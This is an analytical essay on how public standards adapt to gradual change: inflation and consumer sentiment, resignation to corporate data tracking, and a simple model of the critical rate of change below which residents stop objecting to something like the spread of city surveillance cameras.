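U.S. consumer sentiment rose by 24 points between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, although prices were still climbing. This suggests that people had begun to adjust to higher prices, since the rise is hard to explain if they were comparing their bills with a fixed standard. But the index then lost nearly all of that gain. It was 71.7 in January 2025, according to AP's *U.S. consumer sentiment improved this month but remains subdued* (2025), and 51 by November, while inflation stayed around 3%.

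After the war with Iran began in February 2026, energy prices rose and consumer sentiment fell again. *The Fed's worst inflation fears may be coming true* (Ma, 2026) reported that the May reading was the lowest on record at that time. The November reading was 51.5, still 9% below the level before the war (RTTNews, *U.S. Consumer Sentiment Improves More Than Previously Estimated November*, 2026). The December figure comes from Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026).

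The university moved its interviews online in 2024, which probably lowered the scores, so the readings for 2022 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. Sentiment is still low after Econbrowser's correction for this change. The Conference Board, a business research group, runs a survey that focuses more on jobs, and its index reached 103.3 in November 2026 (Cohen 2026, *Consumer sentiment rose to 51.5 in November from 48.0 in October*). Americans seem unhappier about the cost of living than about the economy as a whole.

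### How long past inflation goes on hurting

Cummings and Mahoney estimated in 2023 how quickly people stop minding a burst of inflation, using the historical relationship between inflation and sentiment. They found that the effect shrinks by about 50% a year, which leaves about an eighth of it after three years. An effect that loses a share λ each year has a half-life of log(0.5) / log(1 − λ) years, or about one year for inflation. Applied to the rough rates for life events worked out earlier, the formula gives half-lives of about 0.6 years for marriage and 2.4 years for the death of a spouse.

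Deloitte's *Living in inflation's wake* cites an analysis in which consumers took about two years to get used to new prices. If "used to" means that three-quarters of the effect has gone, this also implies a half-life of one year. This may be the analysis already discussed, so it adds little evidence.

A half-life of one year does not fit the later sentiment data. At that rate, only about 5% of the effect of the 2022 peak would remain by December 2026. In October 2024 Cummings, Harris and Mahoney estimated that the previous three years of inflation were still lowering sentiment by 8.8 points. Without new inflation, that effect would have shrunk to 2.2 points by October 2026 and sentiment should have risen, but it was 26 points lower than in December 2024. Either something else pushed it down, or people forget old prices much more slowly than a one-year half-life implies.

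Paul Krugman thinks something besides nostalgia for old prices must be involved, because that nostalgia should weaken with time. He says he does not really remember what groceries cost in April 2021. Morris and Nir reply that too little time has passed. They estimate what consumers think prices should be by extending the trend from a ten-year period that ended five years ago. In 2026, most years in that period are still years of low inflation. Even if inflation had returned to 2% immediately, prices would not have matched this estimate until April 2029, and at 3.5% a year they would not match it until April 2030.

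These dates depend on the period Morris and Nir chose. They did not measure how quickly people forget, and a shorter period would have given earlier dates. Their model makes an odd prediction that could be used to test it. If inflation had settled at 2%, Americans would have found prices unusually low in the early 2030s, because by then they would have expected prices to keep rising as fast as they did in the early 2020s.

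Jared Bernstein and Daniel Posthumus assume that people's standard adjusts even more slowly to actual prices. For SIEPR's *The way we were* (2026), they predicted sentiment from inflation, unemployment, share prices and consumer spending. Predictions based on data from 1990 to 2019 were accurate for those years but much too high after 2021. When they added the difference between actual prices and where prices would have been had they kept growing at their 2014 to 2019 rate, the gap between predicted and actual sentiment disappeared. Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, likewise reports that the difference between actual prices and their pre-2020 path predicts Americans' feelings about the economy better than the standard indicators do.

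That is weaker evidence than it seems, because any variable that stayed small until 2021 and then became large would have helped close a gap that opened that year. Sentiment in 2024 and 2025 was somewhat better than the expanded model predicted, which suggests that people had partly adjusted to the new prices.

Bernstein and Posthumus also tried their method on 1979 and 1980, when inflation reached 14.6%. The simple model tracked sentiment well, and adding the price level made it slightly worse. They suspect that Americans in 1979 were less shocked because inflation had been high since the mid-1960s. In 2022, nobody under 43 had been alive when inflation last exceeded 7.5%. People who have lived through inflation may therefore get used to it and mind a given rise in prices less.

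### Why people dislike inflation

Stefanie Stantcheva, an economist at Harvard, asked Americans why they dislike inflation. As Cummings, Harris and Mahoney describe her 2024 results, people believe their wages will not keep up with prices. They think companies could raise pay enough to match but choose not to, leaving families to make hard choices about what to buy.

Her respondents also overestimated inflation, putting it at 7.1% on average when the true figure was 3.4%, and they expected 6.3% over the following year. Data from the Federal Reserve (2024) show perceived inflation over the past 12 months rising from 3.5% in late 2022 to 4.6% in late 2023, while actual inflation was falling. The estimates in the two surveys differ, but in both, people overestimated inflation after it had come down. Perhaps some were thinking of how expensive things had become rather than how much prices had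 risen in the past year.

The Richmond Fed's *Households Feeling Down in the Dumps* quotes Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, as saying that most Americans were not content with slower price rises and wanted prices "back where they were before the pandemic". In the terms of the thermostatic model, their preferred level (P*) had stayed near the old prices. But this preference was not firm. Morning Consult's *The Economy Is Thriving, So Why Are Consumers Unhappy?* describes a poll in which people preferred lower prices to a higher income until the pollsters reminded them that a general fall in prices could bring a recession. More then said they would rather prices did not fall.

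Voters are clearly unhappy about higher prices, but no government can safely return the overall price level to where it was. Governments can only try to make particular things cheaper, such as housing or childcare, or help incomes catch up.

### Other reasons for the gloom

Part of the gloom may come from the cost of borrowing, which the consumer price index has left out since 1983, rather than from remembered prices. Marijn Bolhuis, Judd Cramer, Karl Oskar Schulz and Lawrence Summers argue, in a column reposted as Naked Capitalism's *Consumers regard the cost of money* (2024), that consumers count loan payments as part of the cost of living. When they included borrowing costs in measures of inflation, they could account for almost three-quarters of the gap between predicted and actual sentiment in 2023. If they are right, Americans could have been unhappy that year without remembering old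 prices. This explanation is less convincing for 2025, when sentiment collapsed even though the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates.

Party loyalty affects the answers too. Cummings and Mahoney found that Republicans feel about 15 points better than the economy would predict when a Republican is president and about 15 points worse when a Democrat is. Democrats move by only about 6 points each way. The Brookings analysis estimates that this imbalance lowered the index by 3.6 points under Joe Biden. It should then have raised the index by about as much under Donald Trump, a gain of some 7 points from one president to the next, but the index fell by about 20 points in 2025. Partisanship has still become a large influence. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It* reports a gap of 55 points between Republicans and Democrats, compared with 13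 between the top and bottom thirds of earners. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and part of the improvement since then reflects greater optimism among Democrats and independents.

People may also credit themselves for a pay rise and blame others for a price rise. Carson Group's *Consumer Sentiment Sinks as Inflation Outruns Wages* (2026) suggests this, but as an investment firm's opinion, not a finding. Someone whose pay and prices both rise by 5% would then feel that inflation had taken a raise she had earned. This would explain well why workers whose pay has kept up are angry. But sentiment also fell among older people, many of whom live on Social Security payments that rise automatically with inflation, so they have no raise to credit themselves for.

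The complaint about pay is partly accurate. After inflation, the median worker's weekly earnings rose by only 0.3% between the end of 2019 and 2024. Bernstein and Posthumus found that hourly wages rose much faster than grocery prices before the pandemic but only slightly faster afterwards. Workers who expected their pay to buy a little more each year have lost that improvement, even if they are fully used to the new prices.

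Of the rival explanations, new inflation makes the evidence hardest to interpret. Bloomberg's *US inflation rises 0.4% in Oct* (2026) attributes the rise in prices during 2026 to the Iran war, tariffs and the data centre construction boom. In *Links to One Paper and One Speech*, Bernstein (econjared) points out that Americans have had successive price shocks from the pandemic, the tariffs and the war. Each new shock may have reminded people of the earlier ones before they had finished adjusting. The fall from 56.6 to 44.8 between February and May 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how long the 2022 surge stayed in people's minds.

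The fall in sentiment during 2025 is harder to explain, because inflation hardly changed. People may have feared the effects of tariffs, since in November 2025 they expected inflation of 4.5% over the coming year. The most useful evidence on adaptation is from before these shocks. In late 2024, more than two years after inflation peaked, sentiment had improved a great deal but was still lower than economic conditions would once have predicted. This rules out full adjustment within a few months, but it doesn't show whether people would have finished adjusting by 2026 if prices had been stable from then on.

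News coverage may have contributed, since economic reporting was more negative than the data justified for much of the pandemic period. Morris (2026) compares the two explanations in *It's the prices, stupid* and favors high prices. Their effects are hard to separate because journalists report on high prices.

### Why prices are hard to get used to

Grocery prices differ greatly from police cameras and email monitoring. Shoppers see prices every week and can calculate how much they have risen. The increases cost them money, and people adapt to losses more slowly than to gains. The table compares prices with cameras that several city departments add over ten years.

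| | Prices in shops | Cameras added over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| How often people meet the change | Every week | They may pass a new camera without seeing it |
| Whether it comes as a number | On every item and receipt | Only if the city publishes a count |
| What people remember | Roughly what they used to pay | Seldom how many cameras there were |
| Whether it feels like a loss | Yes, because less money is left | Often not, and some residents feel safer |
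| Whom people blame | Companies or the president | Nobody in particular |

These explanations for the slow adjustment are plausible but untested, though there is some evidence that exact numbers matter. Cummings, Mahoney and Giacomo Fraccaroli studied transcripts from six television news outlets between 2004 and 2023. The outlets rarely mentioned petrol prices below $3.50 a gallon, and above that they mentioned them more with every increase. The threshold stayed at $3.50 for two decades while other prices rose by more than half, so journalists were reacting to a lower and lower real price. The fixed number kept them reacting to petrol prices, but no similar number exists for surveillance.

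Slow institutional changes usually lack all five features, though some may have one or two. For example, employees whose company reads their email may know exactly whom to blame but have no number to compare with last year's.

However, these features are not enough to keep a baseline fixed when prices rise slowly. Consumer prices almost doubled between 1990 and 2019, and shoppers saw them every week. Yet Bernstein and Posthumus could explain consumer sentiment in those years without including the price level. Hardly anyone in 2019 was angry that groceries cost more than in 1990, partly because wages had risen too. Americans had come to expect prices to rise by about 2% a year, and they were upset in 2022 because prices had risen above that path.

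The speed of the change therefore matters as well as its features. If shops had spread the extra 15% over 30 years, it would have added about half a percentage point to inflation each year, and shoppers would probably have come to see the higher prices as normal. A city that wanted residents to notice its cameras could print the number of cameras on every local tax bill. This would give residents a figure to remember and a regular reminder, but they would not feel poorer when the number rose.

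## Resignation to online data collection

Printing the number of cameras on every tax bill would achieve little if residents thought it pointless to complain. Researchers have studied this kind of silence most closely in companies' collection of personal data. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to.

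Online tracking grew through small additions. *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, reports that by 2015 a typical American retail chain's privacy policy allowed it to track what customers did on its website and in its emails, buy more information about them from database firms, and locate their phones. Some shops had also installed equipment that recognised customers' phones as they walked in. Facebook began in 2004 as a site for students at one university and gradually let in everyone else from 2006. It added other companies' apps in 2007, and in 2010 it let users tag their friends' locations. Most of these additions offered people something they wanted, such as a discount or an easier way to keep in touch.

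### Data in exchange for discounts

Marketers say that people accept tracking because they get something in return. Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this in a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. In the survey, 91% said it was not fair for companies to collect information without a customer's knowledge in exchange for a discount. Smaller majorities rejected two other bargains, and only about 4% accepted all three.

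Yet 43% said they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in exchange for discounts. The share fell to 33% when interviewers said the supermarket might work out from the data whether they bought low-fat food, and to 21% when they said it might work out details about their family's health.

Turow and colleagues counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had "come to accept" having little. They found that 58% were resigned, and concluded that resignation is why many people appear to be trading their data for benefits.

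Their own figures don't support that step. Resigned people were no more likely than others to take the supermarket's offer. Of those who took it, 57% were resigned, almost the same as in the whole sample, and the correlation between resignation and acceptance was −0.01. Acceptance had a correlation of 0.56 with thinking such bargains fair. The survey does show that customers who take a discount often disapprove of the bargain, since only 32% of those who took the offer thought such bargains fair on average. An imaginary discount is also a poor test of resignation, because people lose nothing by turning it down.

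The measure also barely separates resignation from chance. In the survey, 84% wanted control and 65% accepted that they had little. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people would give both (0.84 × 0.65), and 58% did. Someone who gives both answers may have given up, or may be describing the situation accurately while still hoping to change it. People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to count as resigned, which suggests that the answers may partly reflect an accurate view of the situation. This fits Draper and Turow's view that resignation is a rational response to surveillance.

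### How companies encourage resignation

Draper and Turow also argue that companies' routine practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. Privacy policies are one example, and even their name misleads people. In the 2015 survey, 65% did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. Lawyers who write these policies for large companies have admitted to Turow that they do not design them for ordinary readers. Lorrie Faith Cranor and Aleecia McDonald calculated in 2012 that reading every policy one encountered online would take 25 days a year.

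Most people have stopped trying to control the data companies collect about them online. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), a survey of 5,101 adults, 56% said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and 69% saw the policies as just something to get past. Companies may write long policies mainly to protect themselves in court, so customers' sense of helplessness could be unintended. Companies still benefit from it, because customers who expect to have no control are unlikely to look for the setting that turns tracking off.

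### Normalization and resignation

People who do nothing about tracking may also have come to see it as normal, in which case their preferred level (P*) has moved. Normalization, resignation and willing exchange can look identical from the outside, but they lead to different predictions about how concerned people are and what they do when refusing becomes easy.

| | Concern over the years | When refusing is hard | When refusing is easy |
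|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Falls | Few refuse | Few refuse |
| Resignation | Stays high | Few refuse | Many refuse |
| Willing exchange | Low from the start | Few refuse | Few refuse if they would lose a benefit they value |

Pew surveyed Americans about their data in 2019 and 2023. The table combines the 2023 results with the 2019 figures that Pew repeated for comparison or that Fortune (2019) reported.

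| Share of American adults who | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Are concerned about how companies use their data | Nearly 80% | 81% |
| Are concerned about how the government uses their data | 64% | 71% |
| Feel they have little or no control over the data companies collect | 81% | 73% |
| Understand little or nothing of what companies do with their data | 59% | 67% |

Concern about companies did not fall, although normalization predicts that it would. Nor had people forgotten how things used to be. According to CU Times (2019), 70% of adults in the earlier Pew survey thought their data was less secure than five years before, and 62% thought it impossible to get through daily life without companies collecting data about them. The rise in concern about the government came from Republicans. The share of them who were concerned rose from 63% under a Republican president to 77% under a Democratic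 one, so the rise probably has more to do with party than with data.

Researchers at the Annenberg School repeated their resignation questions in 2022. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, report that 74% of 2,014 internet users were resigned, up from 58%. But nearly all of the later group answered online instead of by telephone, which can change how people respond. One table in the report words the second statement as "come to believe" instead of "come to accept", and people can more easily agree that they believe something unwelcome than that they accept it. Pew found that a slightly smaller share of Americans felt they had no control in 2023 than in 2019. Both sets of surveys show that most Americans feel powerless over their data, but they differ on whether the feeling is spreading.

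Steady concern is also weaker evidence against normalization than it looks. Tracking grew a great deal between these surveys, so concern should have risen if people's standard had stayed fixed. The share who were concerned at all could not rise much above 81%, but the share who were very concerned about companies had plenty of room to rise, since it was only 35% in Pew Research Center's 2023 survey. People may have got used to older kinds of tracking, such as cookies, while objecting to newer ones. They would then give the same answer in each survey even though their baseline had moved, as it does with weather.

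Younger people may be more used to tracking. YouGov found in January 2026 that 74% of Americans over 65 prioritised data privacy, compared with 47% of those under 30. The gap could reflect generational amnesia, since adults under 30 have hardly known an internet without tracking, but people may also become more careful as they acquire savings and medical records. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

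### Students on Facebook

People's behavior is harder to dismiss than their answers to pollsters. In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from 2005 to 2011, most of whom were undergraduates at the start. Once a year they recorded what each profile showed to network members who were not the user's friends.

| Share showing this to strangers in the network | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
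|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

Until 2009 these users shared less with strangers every year, though people who were getting used to exposure would be expected to share more. They may have hidden more without wanting more privacy than before, because Facebook was opening to parents and employers. They were also getting older and looking for jobs.

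Then some of the hidden information became public again. In December 2009 Facebook introduced new privacy settings, and in April 2010 it began turning entries such as schools, hometowns and favourite bands into links to public pages. The screen offering this change had buttons for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" but none for refusing, though users could choose pages one at a time through a smaller-print option. The items that reappeared were the ones Facebook had converted, while others, such as dates of birth and political affiliations, continued to disappear from public view. This makes it unlikely that users had simply become more relaxed about privacy. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the 2009 changes had overridden choices users had already made, such as letting only friends see their friend list.

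Most of the converted items were still more visible in May 2011 than before the change. Some users probably never noticed, and others may have decided that hiding the items again was pointless if Facebook could undo it, but the profile data can't distinguish the two groups.

Over the same years, these users were probably revealing more to Facebook itself, to other companies' apps and, indirectly, to advertisers. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount of information the average user shared was doubling every year. Stutzman and colleagues suggest that detailed settings for what other people could see made users feel in control and drew their attention away from what the company could see. In thermostatic terms, users corrected the exposure they could see and change. Facebook gave them no comparable setting for its own access to their data.

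### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites, in a message with buttons to allow or refuse. This made refusing much easier. Until then, users who objected had to find a setting that limited tracking, and most left it unchanged.

Most people refused to be tracked. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated that only about 4% of American users were allowing tracking. Other companies, counting in different ways, reported rates several times higher, though generally still below half. By any of these counts, most users' earlier habit of leaving the setting alone was a poor guide to what they wanted. This is what we would expect if people had been resigned to tracking, and it is evidence against the marketers' claim that they had knowingly agreed to the exchange.

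Responses to the prompt don't measure how much people mind tracking. Refusing took one tap and the app kept working, so even someone who had got used to tracking had no reason to allow it. Before 2021, many users may also have been unaware of this tracking or of the setting that limited it, which would be a failure to notice. In the 2022 Annenberg survey, 24% wrongly believed that federal law required companies to ask people to opt in to tracking, and another 45% did not know. People who think the law protects them have no reason to look for a setting. A better test would have surveyed users about their knowledge and sense of control before the prompt appeared, then recorded which button each of them pressed.

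The prompt also changed the default, so apps could no longer track users who did nothing. People rarely get a yes-or-no choice about a gradual change, and an employee who dislikes depending on AI tools at work may never get one.

### Privacy laws and scandals

People who have given up on protecting their own data still want the government to regulate how companies use it. In 2022, 79% of Americans told Turow and colleagues that it was urgent for Congress to do so. In 2023, 72% told Pew Research Center that they wanted more regulation of companies, including majorities in both parties, and only 7% wanted less. That would be +65 on Wlezien's measure of net support. Pollsters can therefore detect the demand, but politicians face too little pressure to act on it. That pressure is harder to build when both parties' supporters agree and neither party gains from raising the matter.

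Public concern was high long before governments passed strong privacy laws, so the timing does not suggest that concern built up until politicians gave in. In 2005, 66% of American internet users disagreed that it was fine for their supermarket to keep detailed records of what they bought.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, also began with officials. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance strengthened the proposal and helped it through the European Parliament. The regulation had passed two years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, so it was not a response to the news that the political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users.

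California's privacy law owes more to scandal and to one campaigner. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid to collect enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot. The Cambridge Analytica scandal was in the news while he was collecting them, and in June 2018 the legislature passed a privacy law in return for his withdrawing the measure. Two years later he put a stricter version to the voters, and about 56% approved it. Like iPhone users, most of these voters chose more privacy when asked a simple question, although a ballot measure differs in that people are choosing for everyone and know the result will bind the companies.

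Both laws still leave much of the work to individuals. Companies in Europe rely on consent more often than on any other legal basis for using data, and California requires companies to post a notice that people can click to stop the sale of their information. Turow and colleagues argue that consent cannot work when people neither understand what companies do nor believe they can control it. In their survey, 77% of respondents answered nine or fewer of 17 basic factual questions correctly. A law that relies on resigned people to click more buttons may therefore change little, unless refusing is as easy as it was on the iPhone.

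## How slow a change must be to escape reaction

Resigned customers don't complain about the gap between what they have and what they want, even though it bothers them. A slow change may also escape complaint because the gap never gets big enough to bother people. Whether the gap gets that big depends on how fast the change happens and how fast people's standards adjust to it.

People seldom act on small gaps. The political scientist Stimson writes that change happens only when "the threshold of normal public inattention is crossed". According to notes on his 1991 book *Public Opinion in America* at adambrown.info, politicians provoke a backlash when they stray too far outside a "zone of acquiescence". The reaction threshold, θ, is the smallest gap that makes people ask for a change. Neither source gives a value for θ.

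### A standard that follows at a fixed rate

A simple model can show how θ and the speed of a change combine. It joins the thermostatic model to Frederick and Loewenstein's adaptation equation. It is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose that the actual level of a policy, P, starts at the level people want and then grows by v points a year. The preferred level, P*, follows it:

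dP*/dt = λ(P − P*)

The left side is the speed at which the standard moves. The adaptation rate λ is the share of the gap that closes each year. (Because the gap closes continuously, a λ of 0.2 removes 18% of a one-off gap over a full year.) Let G be the gap P − P*, the amount by which the policy exceeds what people want. Growth in the policy widens G by v a year and adaptation narrows it by λG, so:

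dG/dt = v − λG

With no gap at the start, the gap after t years is:

G = (v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The term e^(−λt) shrinks towards zero, so the gap grows quickly at first and then levels off at v/λ. By then the standard is moving as fast as the policy and stays a fixed distance behind it. People react only if the gap exceeds θ, so they never react to a steady change at or below the critical rate λθ, however far it goes. Sedgwick suspected that frogs in slowly heated water had a limit of this kind.

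Suppose a city has cameras on 20 streets, which is as many as residents want. Let λ be 0.2 and θ be 10, so that residents object once there are ten more camera streets than they would like. The critical rate is then two streets a year. If the city adds one street a year, the gap never passes 5, and after 50 years there are cameras on 70 streets and residents want about 65. If the city adds four a year, the gap would eventually approach 20, and it passes 10 after about 3.5 years. Residents then object to cameras on about 34 streets, though they would have accepted 70 if the city had added them more slowly.

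The standard trails the policy by 1/λ, or five years, which is within the range of two to eight years that Moore and colleagues estimated for weather.

### The same mathematics in climate science

Climate scientists use almost identical algebra for the opposite problem, in which a system fails to keep up with conditions that change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes this as rate-induced tipping. In its simplest model, an equilibrium drifts at a steady speed and the system keeps moving towards it. The system's lag settles at the drift speed divided by the rate at which it tracks the equilibrium, and the system tips if the lag exceeds a fixed distance. The critical drift speed is therefore the tracking rate multiplied by that distance, which is the same formula as λθ with different symbols.

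People object to a change when their standard for what is normal lags behind it. Slow change is therefore the greater threat, because their standard keeps up with it and they don't object. This differs from climate change, where faster change is more dangerous because the harm comes from falling behind.

Ashwin and colleagues also give an example in which a simple model of this kind overestimates the critical rate fourfold if the edge of the stable region is taken as the limit. In their example, the pull towards the equilibrium weakens as the system moves away from it. Similarly, residents might get used to small gaps easily but adjust more slowly as the gap widens. If λ fell evenly from 0.2 for a tiny gap to 0.1 for a gap of 10, the critical rate would be one street a year instead of two.

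The total size of the change matters as well as its speed. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) models a species whose habitat shifts and proves that the species does not tip into extinction if the total shift is small enough, however fast it happens. Similarly, our city could add nine streets overnight without passing θ. It could also add 15 streets over about four and a half years, at 3.3 a year, and then stop without provoking a reaction. The limit of two a year applies only to a change that continues indefinitely.

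### When part of the standard stays put

The critical rate exists because the whole standard adapts in the end. That is a strong assumption. The participants who judged share prices, for example, gave extra weight to the first price they had seen. Suppose that only a share α of people's standard adapts and the rest stays at the starting level. The gap becomes:

G = (1 − α)vt + α(v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

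The second part levels off as before, but the first keeps growing for as long as the policy does. If α is 0.8 and the city adds cameras to one street a year, the second part settles at 4 and the first grows by 0.2 a year. Together they reach 10 after about 30 years, when the city has cameras on 50 streets. The table shows when residents object and, in brackets, how many streets have cameras by then.

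| Streets added each year | Standard stays at 20 | Whole standard adapts | 80% of the standard adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years (30) | Never | 80 years (60) |
| 1 | 10 years (30) | Never | 30 years (50) |
| 2 | 5 years (30) | Never | 9 years (37) |
| 4 | 2.5 years (30) | 3.5 years (34) | 3 years (33) |

If any part of the residents' standard is fixed, slowing the change can only delay their objection. However slowly the city makes the change, residents object before the number reaches 70, because by then the fixed fifth of their standard alone produces a gap of 10.

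A nerve can adapt to an electric current that rises slowly. An influential theory by Hill predicted that the current must rise at a certain critical rate or faster to make the nerve fire, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley expected the same of their 1952 model. *Quantitative Modeling of Currents from a Voltage Gated Ion Channel* quotes them as writing that a current rising slowly enough "will never evoke a regenerative response".

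Normal nerves do not behave like this. *Breakdown of accommodation in nerve* (Hennings, Arendt-Nielsen and Andersen, 2005) reports that they fire at a nearly constant strength of current, however slowly the current rises. Experimenters have found a critical slope only in nerves in an abnormal electrical state. In a computer model, Hennings and colleagues removed the critical slope by letting 2.5% of the sodium channels, the pores that start the nerve's signal, stay active when the others shut off. A slow current still had to reach about twice the strength of the weakest steady current that makes the nerve fire. They also cite a later analysis in which Hodgkin and Huxley's own equations do respond to a slow current.

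Yeast cells seem to have a critical rate of change below which they don't react. *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* (Thiemicke and Neuert, 2023) reviews experiments in which researchers raised the salt concentration around yeast at different speeds. The cells switched on their stress response only if both the concentration and its rate of increase passed a threshold. When the researchers deleted the gene for one enzyme, only the concentration threshold remained. In a later, severe salt shock, cells that had experienced a quick rise survived ten times better than untreated cells, while those that had experienced a slow rise survived only five times better.

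Living things can therefore have either kind of response, and neither nerves nor yeast can tell us which kind a public has.

### Reactions that come too late

A reaction after 30 years is useful only if the city can still go back. Suppose the police stop training officers for foot patrols when the cameras arrive, and the last trained officers have retired after 20 years. If 80% of the standard adapts, residents object within those 20 years only if the city adds more than about 1.3 streets a year. There is again a critical rate, and it depends partly on the deadline. A city that stayed just below that rate would have added about 25 streets by the time the patrols were gone.

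Residents who judge by a fixed standard can also fail to react before the deadline, but only if the city adds fewer than ten streets in the 20 years, a change they would not have minded anyway.

The point of no return might instead depend on the number of cameras. If the city could not manage without them once they covered 45 streets, residents would object in time if the cameras spread by two streets a year, since they would object at 37 streets, but too late if the cameras spread by one street a year, since they would not object until 50.

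Even when people react in time and get everything they ask for, they may not restore the earlier state. When residents object at 50 streets, they want 40, twice what they wanted at the start. At four streets a year, they object at 33 and want 23. Slow change therefore lasts even when the public wins, because by then people have forgotten or discounted much of what they would once have demanded.

### New generations, rising thresholds and incidents

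Baselines also move because people die and others take their place. If nobody ever adapted, everyone would keep as their standard the number of camera streets when they entered adulthood. With people spread evenly over 60 adult years, the average adult would judge by the city of 30 years ago, so the gap would settle at 30 times the yearly increase. With θ at 10, the critical rate is a third of a street a year, one-sixth of the rate when λ is 0.2. Generational replacement alone can therefore hide only very slow changes.

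The average also hides differences between age groups. If the city adds one street every four years, the average gap is 7.5 streets and a typical resident sees nothing to complain about. But the gap is 15 for the oldest residents and more than 10 for a third of adults, while the young see hardly any change. Fishers in the Gulf of California show roughly this pattern. Any public reaction then depends on whether the older third can persuade the rest.

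Generational replacement matters more when people adapt only in part, because the fixed part of the standard disappears with the people who hold it. Suppose newcomers keep a fifth of their standard at the level they first encountered and let the rest adapt. At one street a year, the fixed part contributes 0.2 × 30, or 6, to the average gap and the adapting part contributes about 3.7. The gap settles at 9.7, just below the threshold, so the reaction that would have come after 30 years without replacement never happens. This result is sensitive to the rate of change, since a city adding 1.1 streets a year would still provoke a reaction.

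The threshold may rise with the number of camera streets. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that people notice a difference between two weights only if it is a certain proportion of the weight, so an extra book that is obvious in an empty bag goes unnoticed in a full one. Suppose that residents object only when the gap reaches a quarter of the present number of camera streets. The critical rate is then a percentage, about 6.7% a year with λ at 0.2. The city could increase the number at that rate indefinitely without the gap ever seeming large. The number would double roughly every ten years, and each year's addition would be larger than the last.

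A sudden incident can provoke a reaction to a change that is otherwise slow enough to escape one. *Slope-Based Stochastic Resonance* describes a similar effect in a model nerve cell. The cell does not fire when a current rises more slowly than 0.55 nanoamperes per millisecond, but random fluctuations on top of the current can make it fire. In a city, a wrongful arrest or a leak of recordings might act like such a fluctuation by making people mind a gap they had tolerated. At one street a year the gap is close to 5, so an incident that temporarily lowered θ to 4 would set off protests. If such an incident had a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 79%.

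If an incident happened after 50 years, residents would still want cameras on 65 of the 70 streets, so they might settle for taking them down on five. To get more removed, campaigners would have to change what people want as well as make them angry. Coggins and colleagues think a war, a depression or a successful social movement can change people's absolute preferences, and that such changes tend to last whichever party governs. But a terrorist attack could raise the number of cameras people want by more than a scandal lowers it.

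### What researchers have measured

The closest thing to a measured critical rate comes from inflation, the rate at which prices rise. Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, used the University of Michigan's consumer survey from 1978 to 2024 to estimate the inflation rate at which Americans start paying attention to it. He measured attention by how much people raise their forecasts when inflation is higher than they expected. For each percentage point of unexpected inflation, they raised their forecasts by 0.18 points when inflation was below about 4% a year and by 0.35 points when it was above that.

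Pfäuti found a single threshold, with no sign that attention rose with inflation below or above it. A critical rate would produce this pattern, though he had other explanations in mind, such as people becoming less certain about future prices. Other methods give similar figures. *Inflation Thresholds and Inattention* puts the threshold between 2% and 4%. In *Inflation and attention thresholds*, Korenok, Munro and Chen used internet searches and Twitter posts and found thresholds in most of the 37 countries they studied, including one of 3.55% for the United States.

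Hubert (2024), in *Attention to inflation depends on its level*, counted French tweets and press articles from 2011 to 2022 and found a threshold for attention at about 2.5% inflation. He notes that the threshold is higher or absent in countries with a history of high inflation. People there seem to have got used to how fast prices rise as well as to how high they are.

The camera model would fail if residents came to expect cameras on one more street every year. Their standard would then include each new street, so a steady increase would leave no gap between what they expected and what they saw. They would object only if the city added streets faster, as Americans objected when inflation rose above its usual 2% in 2021.

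These thresholds mark when people start paying attention, but a shopper who notices inflation may not demand anything from the government. They also give only the product λθ, so we cannot tell from them whether people adapt slowly and object to small gaps or adapt fast and tolerate large ones. The table summarizes what is known about each part of the model.

| Quantity | What researchers have measured | What they have not |
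|---|---|---|
| Speed of the change (v) | Prices, budgets and temperatures, over decades | Many institutional changes, which nobody counts |
| Adaptation rate (λ) | Years for weather, roughly a year for inflation on a disputed estimate, and months or hours for income | The rate for any public policy |
| Reaction threshold (θ) | Nothing directly | The gap at which people ask for a change, and whether it grows with the level |
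| Share that adapts (α) | Signs that starting levels and some losses go on counting | A figure for any policy |
| Critical rate (λθ) | Inflation of about 2.5% to 4% a year, for attention | The rate for any demand on government |
| Time left to correct | Nothing general, since it differs from case to case | How it compares with the delay before people react |

The gaps in the table matter because the critical rate depends heavily on λ. With θ at 10, the critical rate is one street a year if λ is 0.1 and five if λ is 0.5. The evidence from other fields covers that range of λ and more.

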